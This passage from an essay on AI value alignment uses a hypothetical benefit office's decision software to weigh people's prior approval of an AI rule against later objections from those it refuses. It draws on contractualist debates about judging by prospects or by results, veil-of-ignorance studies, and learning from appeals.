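People who approve a rule in advance have to predict whether they could bear its worst result, and people often predict their feelings badly. Later objections can therefore show whether they could keep their original agreement. The objections are weak evidence against the rule if refused applicants are merely annoyed, but if many of them are evicted, the office has good reason to reconsider it, even though all of them approved it beforehand.

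### The case for later objection

The applicant also knows more in June than she did in March. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* that people who help train an AI system cannot foresee its decisions. They imagine members of the public voting on principles, such as putting the common good before individual preferences, for software that advises judges on sentencing. After training, the software recommends long prison sentences for minor drug offences. The voters chose the principles fairly, but they could not have predicted this result and may not understand it even afterwards.

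According to Schuster and Kilov, people can have two kinds of reason to accept a decision they disagree with. They may trust the decision-maker's judgement, as they trust a surgeon's, or they may accept the procedure, as they accept an election their candidate lost. Schuster and Kilov think that current methods of training AI on human judgements give people neither kind of reason to accept an AI's morally controversial decisions.

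Voters can't foresee how judges and officials will apply a law either, yet most people accept government by law. Schuster and Kilov argue that this is because unelected officials are under indirect democratic control and can give reasons for their decisions, which people can then contest. They therefore recommend focusing less on involving the public in training AI and more on making AI accountable to the people it makes decisions about. The reasons an AI system gives must be the ones that produced the decision. If the stated reason is an applicant's income but the system actually misread her lease, she will waste her appeal proving her income.

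The refused applicant also bears the consequences of the decision, so she is entitled to an answer from the office. But this also makes her biased, so her objection can't settle the matter by itself.

### Reasonable rejection

T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, takes individual objections seriously without letting each person who loses out overrule everyone else. An action is right if it can be justified to each person, meaning it follows a principle nobody could reasonably reject. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that people may reject a principle only because of what it does to an individual, and only if their complaint is stronger than the complaints others would have against the alternatives.

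Small complaints from different people don't add up to a large one. If doctors can either save Ann's life or prevent mild headaches in any number of other people, they should save Ann, because nobody with a headache has a complaint as strong as hers. When two patients need the same kidney, the one who doesn't get it cannot reasonably reject the decision merely because she lost, since the other patient would have had an equally strong complaint.

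Scanlon's test is harder to apply when nobody yet knows who will lose. People's complaints could be about their prospects before the decision or the results afterwards. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defended judging by prospects. Frick's main example, as Rüger describes it, is a virus that will kill a million children unless they all receive one of two vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.

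Rüger scores full health as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0. The expected score for each child under vaccine 2 is then:

(0.999 × 10) + (0.001 × 0) = 9.99

Vaccine 1 gives each child 8, so vaccine 2 offers every child better prospects. But about 1,000 children will die from the virus if they all get it. If a complaint is measured by how much better a child would have done with the other vaccine, the two standards disagree:

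| Strongest individual complaint | Against vaccine 1 | Against vaccine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by prospects | 9.99 − 8 = 1.99 | None |
| Judged by results | 10 − 8 = 2 | 8 − 0 = 8 |

Judging by prospects favours vaccine 2, and the doctors could tell the parents of a child who died that they had chosen what was best for that child given what they knew. Judging by results instead favours vaccine 1, because death is much worse than a paralysed leg.

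The benefit office presents the same conflict. All 1,000 applicants gain from the software if it is judged by their prospects. But if it is judged by results, each of the 50 wrongly refused has a complaint of 400, while nobody the clerks paid late has a complaint of more than 30. Judging by results seems too strict here, because it would rule out many useful systems that occasionally do serious harm.

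### When good prospects depend on ignorance

Rüger objects that judging by prospects gives too much importance to what the decision-maker happens to know. Suppose a third vaccine cures 999,000 children but can't help 1,000 who have a particular gene. If the doctors know who those children are, Frick's view forbids the vaccine, because each of the 1,000 has a strong complaint. If a computer failure then destroys the list of names, every child again appears to have a 99.9% chance of being cured, and Frick's view permits the vaccine, even though the same number of children will die for the same reason.

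Rüger's other example involves a villain with 26 hostages. The villain will either kill one of them or injure the other 25, leaving each of those with a score of 9.5 out of 10. If everyone knows who would die, both standards favour the injuries, because no injured person's complaint is as strong as that of the person killed. If nobody knows, each hostage's expected score is:

- one death: (25 × 10 + 1 × 0) ÷ 26 ≈ 9.62
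- 25 injuries: (25 × 9.5 + 1 × 10) ÷ 26 ≈ 9.52

If we judge by people's prospects, we now favour the option that leads to the death. Rüger argues that judging this way lets many small harms outweigh one large harm, which contractualism was supposed to prevent.

This objection matters for software because a developer can often find out whom a system will fail. If the benefit software cannot read handwritten leases, the office can identify the applicants at risk by looking at their files. Once it has looked, it can no longer tell all 1,000 applicants that they each have a 95% chance of being paid. Frick allows decision-makers to remain ignorant when finding out would be unreasonably expensive. By the same reasoning, an office that could check at reasonable expense should do so before defending the software by citing the applicants' average chance of being paid.

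Scanlon first favoured judging by results but has since changed position, crediting an early version of Frick's article. Rüger prefers an amended form of judging by results. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with. The philosopher Tomi Francis criticises both standards and argues that preventing a small risk of serious harm to many people should sometimes take priority over saving a few people from certain harm.

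The dispute over whether to adopt a risky system matters much less once someone appeals. By then, the office can find out that it wrongly refused a particular applicant. She will lose 400 if it does nothing, so her prospects and her result are the same. Both standards therefore favour correcting the mistake, unless doing so would impose a comparable loss on somebody else.

### Approval that lasts

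Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) had already combined earlier approval with later experience. He argues that because people reasonably disagree about morality, developers should look for a fair way to choose principles instead of building in the moral theory they think is true. He considers choosing principles behind the veil of ignorance, and also agreeing on principles that people with different beliefs can each support for their own reasons. Such an agreement is stable only if people still endorse the principles after seeing them in practice.

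This condition makes the applicant's approval in March provisional. It doesn't require her to accept every verdict, since she can appeal against a mistake and still endorse the principle. But it doesn't specify how many people must continue to endorse a principle, or which ones. If 950 applicants still support the software and the 50 it refused do not, the agreement would be stable under a majority test, but Scanlon would ask whether any of the 50 could reasonably reject the principle.

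People might also keep endorsing a system because they don't know what it does. Gabriel's 2022 essay offers a partial remedy by applying Rawls's publicity requirement to AI. Under this requirement, developers should test their systems before using them and explain in plain language how well they perform, so that the public can debate them.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) reject the common aims of making AI follow human intentions or making it "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that these aims give too little guidance when several parties are involved, and do not take seriously the need to justify an AI system's actions to the people affected. They propose instead aligning AI with principles that result from fair processes. For example, if a landlord asks an AI system to choose a tenant, the applicants' claims matter as well as the landlord's wishes.

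A fair process for choosing principles may still lead to bad decisions. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, traces misalignment to objectives, information, and whose interests a system serves. A fair vote might give the benefit software a good objective, but it would not help the software read a handwritten lease.

These arguments suggest that impartial earlier approval is the better guide to choosing a rule, provided that people know the risks, and that later objections are better at exposing mistakes and unforeseen consequences. An objection deserves least weight when the office disclosed the risk, applied the rule correctly and left the applicant in a position that people could reasonably bear. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly treats human preferences as evidence about how to align AI, but not as the final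 standard.

### Choosing behind a veil

Developers could ask people to choose an AI system's principles behind a veil of ignorance, before they know how those principles will affect them. Weidinger and colleagues tested this with the harvesting game. In most versions, the veil made people more likely to help the worst-off and to keep their principle when it stopped benefiting them. Politics had little influence on these choices. In study 1, participants' position between liberal and conservative explained only 2.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil. This suggests the method might help people with different politics agree, although the game did not involve a politically divisive issue.

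Hiding someone's position is much harder in real life. The researchers could conceal a field they had assigned a few minutes earlier, but they could not make a benefit claimant forget that she claims benefits. A developer could ask people to imagine not knowing their position, but those people would still have to understand what each position is like. The American non-claimants in Dong and colleagues' study barely changed their answers when they imagined claiming a benefit. People behind a veil may therefore be impartial between positions they misunderstand.

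### Asking the people affected

Another approach is to ask the people who will live with the decisions. Members of the team behind the harvesting game write in Nautilus' *Who should make the rules that govern AI?* that everyone affected by AI should have a say in its principles. A small group has little influence in an ordinary sample of the public, even if the decisions matter most to that group. In Dong's US study, giving claimants and non-claimants equal weight would have more than doubled the claimants' effect on the overall average.

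The people affected may also disregard other people's interests. Claimants who already receive payments may want no change, first-time applicants may want faster decisions, and taxpayers have a stake too. Somebody has to decide who counts as affected and how much weight each group gets, and asking those groups does not settle that.

Developers could have an AI system simulate the people affected, which would be cheaper than consulting them. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) contrasts a proposal for AI to anticipate those people's counterarguments with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's requirement of actual discussion with them. It cites evidence that simulations by current language models still fall short on ethically contested questions. An applicant who has actually been refused can also mention a problem that nobody thought to include in the simulation.

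The options a question offers also affect people's answers. In the kidney allocation studies in *Indecision Modeling* (2020), participants who had to choose between two patients overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the one who had one fewer drink a week. Offering a third option, such as refusing to decide or tossing a coin, changed the preferences people expressed. A forced choice can therefore make people seem to hold a firm principle about a trivial difference.

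Dong's team asked claimants what they wanted but did not run a welfare system based on their answers, so it is unknown whether claimants would have been more willing to accept that system's verdicts.

### Asking again after the results

Asking people whether they still endorse a system after living with it would test Gabriel's condition directly. It would also let them report what they have learned, for example, that appeals take a year.

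But knowing the results makes people less impartial. The 950 applicants whom the software paid early would vote to keep it no matter how much the other 50 had lost. A second vote could keep a system that everyone had good reason to reject beforehand. The office could reduce this problem by using the second round to collect facts, then giving them to people who don't yet know how the system will treat them.

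This method is largely untested. In the experiments that questioned people before and after an outcome, no one who had approved a system was asked whether to keep it after it had actually ruled against them. San Francisco's survey about its new school start times also did not show whether individuals had changed their minds.

### Learning from successful appeals

An office can also use successful appeals to improve its rules. If most applicants who win have handwritten leases, it could send all such leases to a clerk, which would also protect applicants who never appeal. It would first have to find out why each appeal succeeded, since some applicants win only by supplying a missing document.

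Unfortunately, people appeal only against mistakes that hurt them. Suppose that 200 ineligible people also apply to the benefit office and that the software pays 10 of them by mistake. After a series of successful appeals, the office makes the software more lenient:

| Mistakes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants refused | 50 | 10 |
| Ineligible applicants paid | 10 | 60 |

The total number of mistakes would rise from 60 to 70, but the office might conclude that the software had improved, because successful appeals would fall and nobody appeals against a payment they shouldn't have received. The new version might still be better if refusing an eligible person does much more harm than paying an ineligible one, but the office couldn't learn that from the appeals alone. Social media platforms have less of this problem, because people who report a post can complain if the platform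 leaves it up.

Published appeal records show how often platforms reversed their decisions, but not whether those reversals led to better rules. A government with many benefit offices could test this by having half of them, chosen at random, revise their rules in response to successful appeals. Independent staff could then check a random sample of each office's payments and refusals, including those nobody had challenged.
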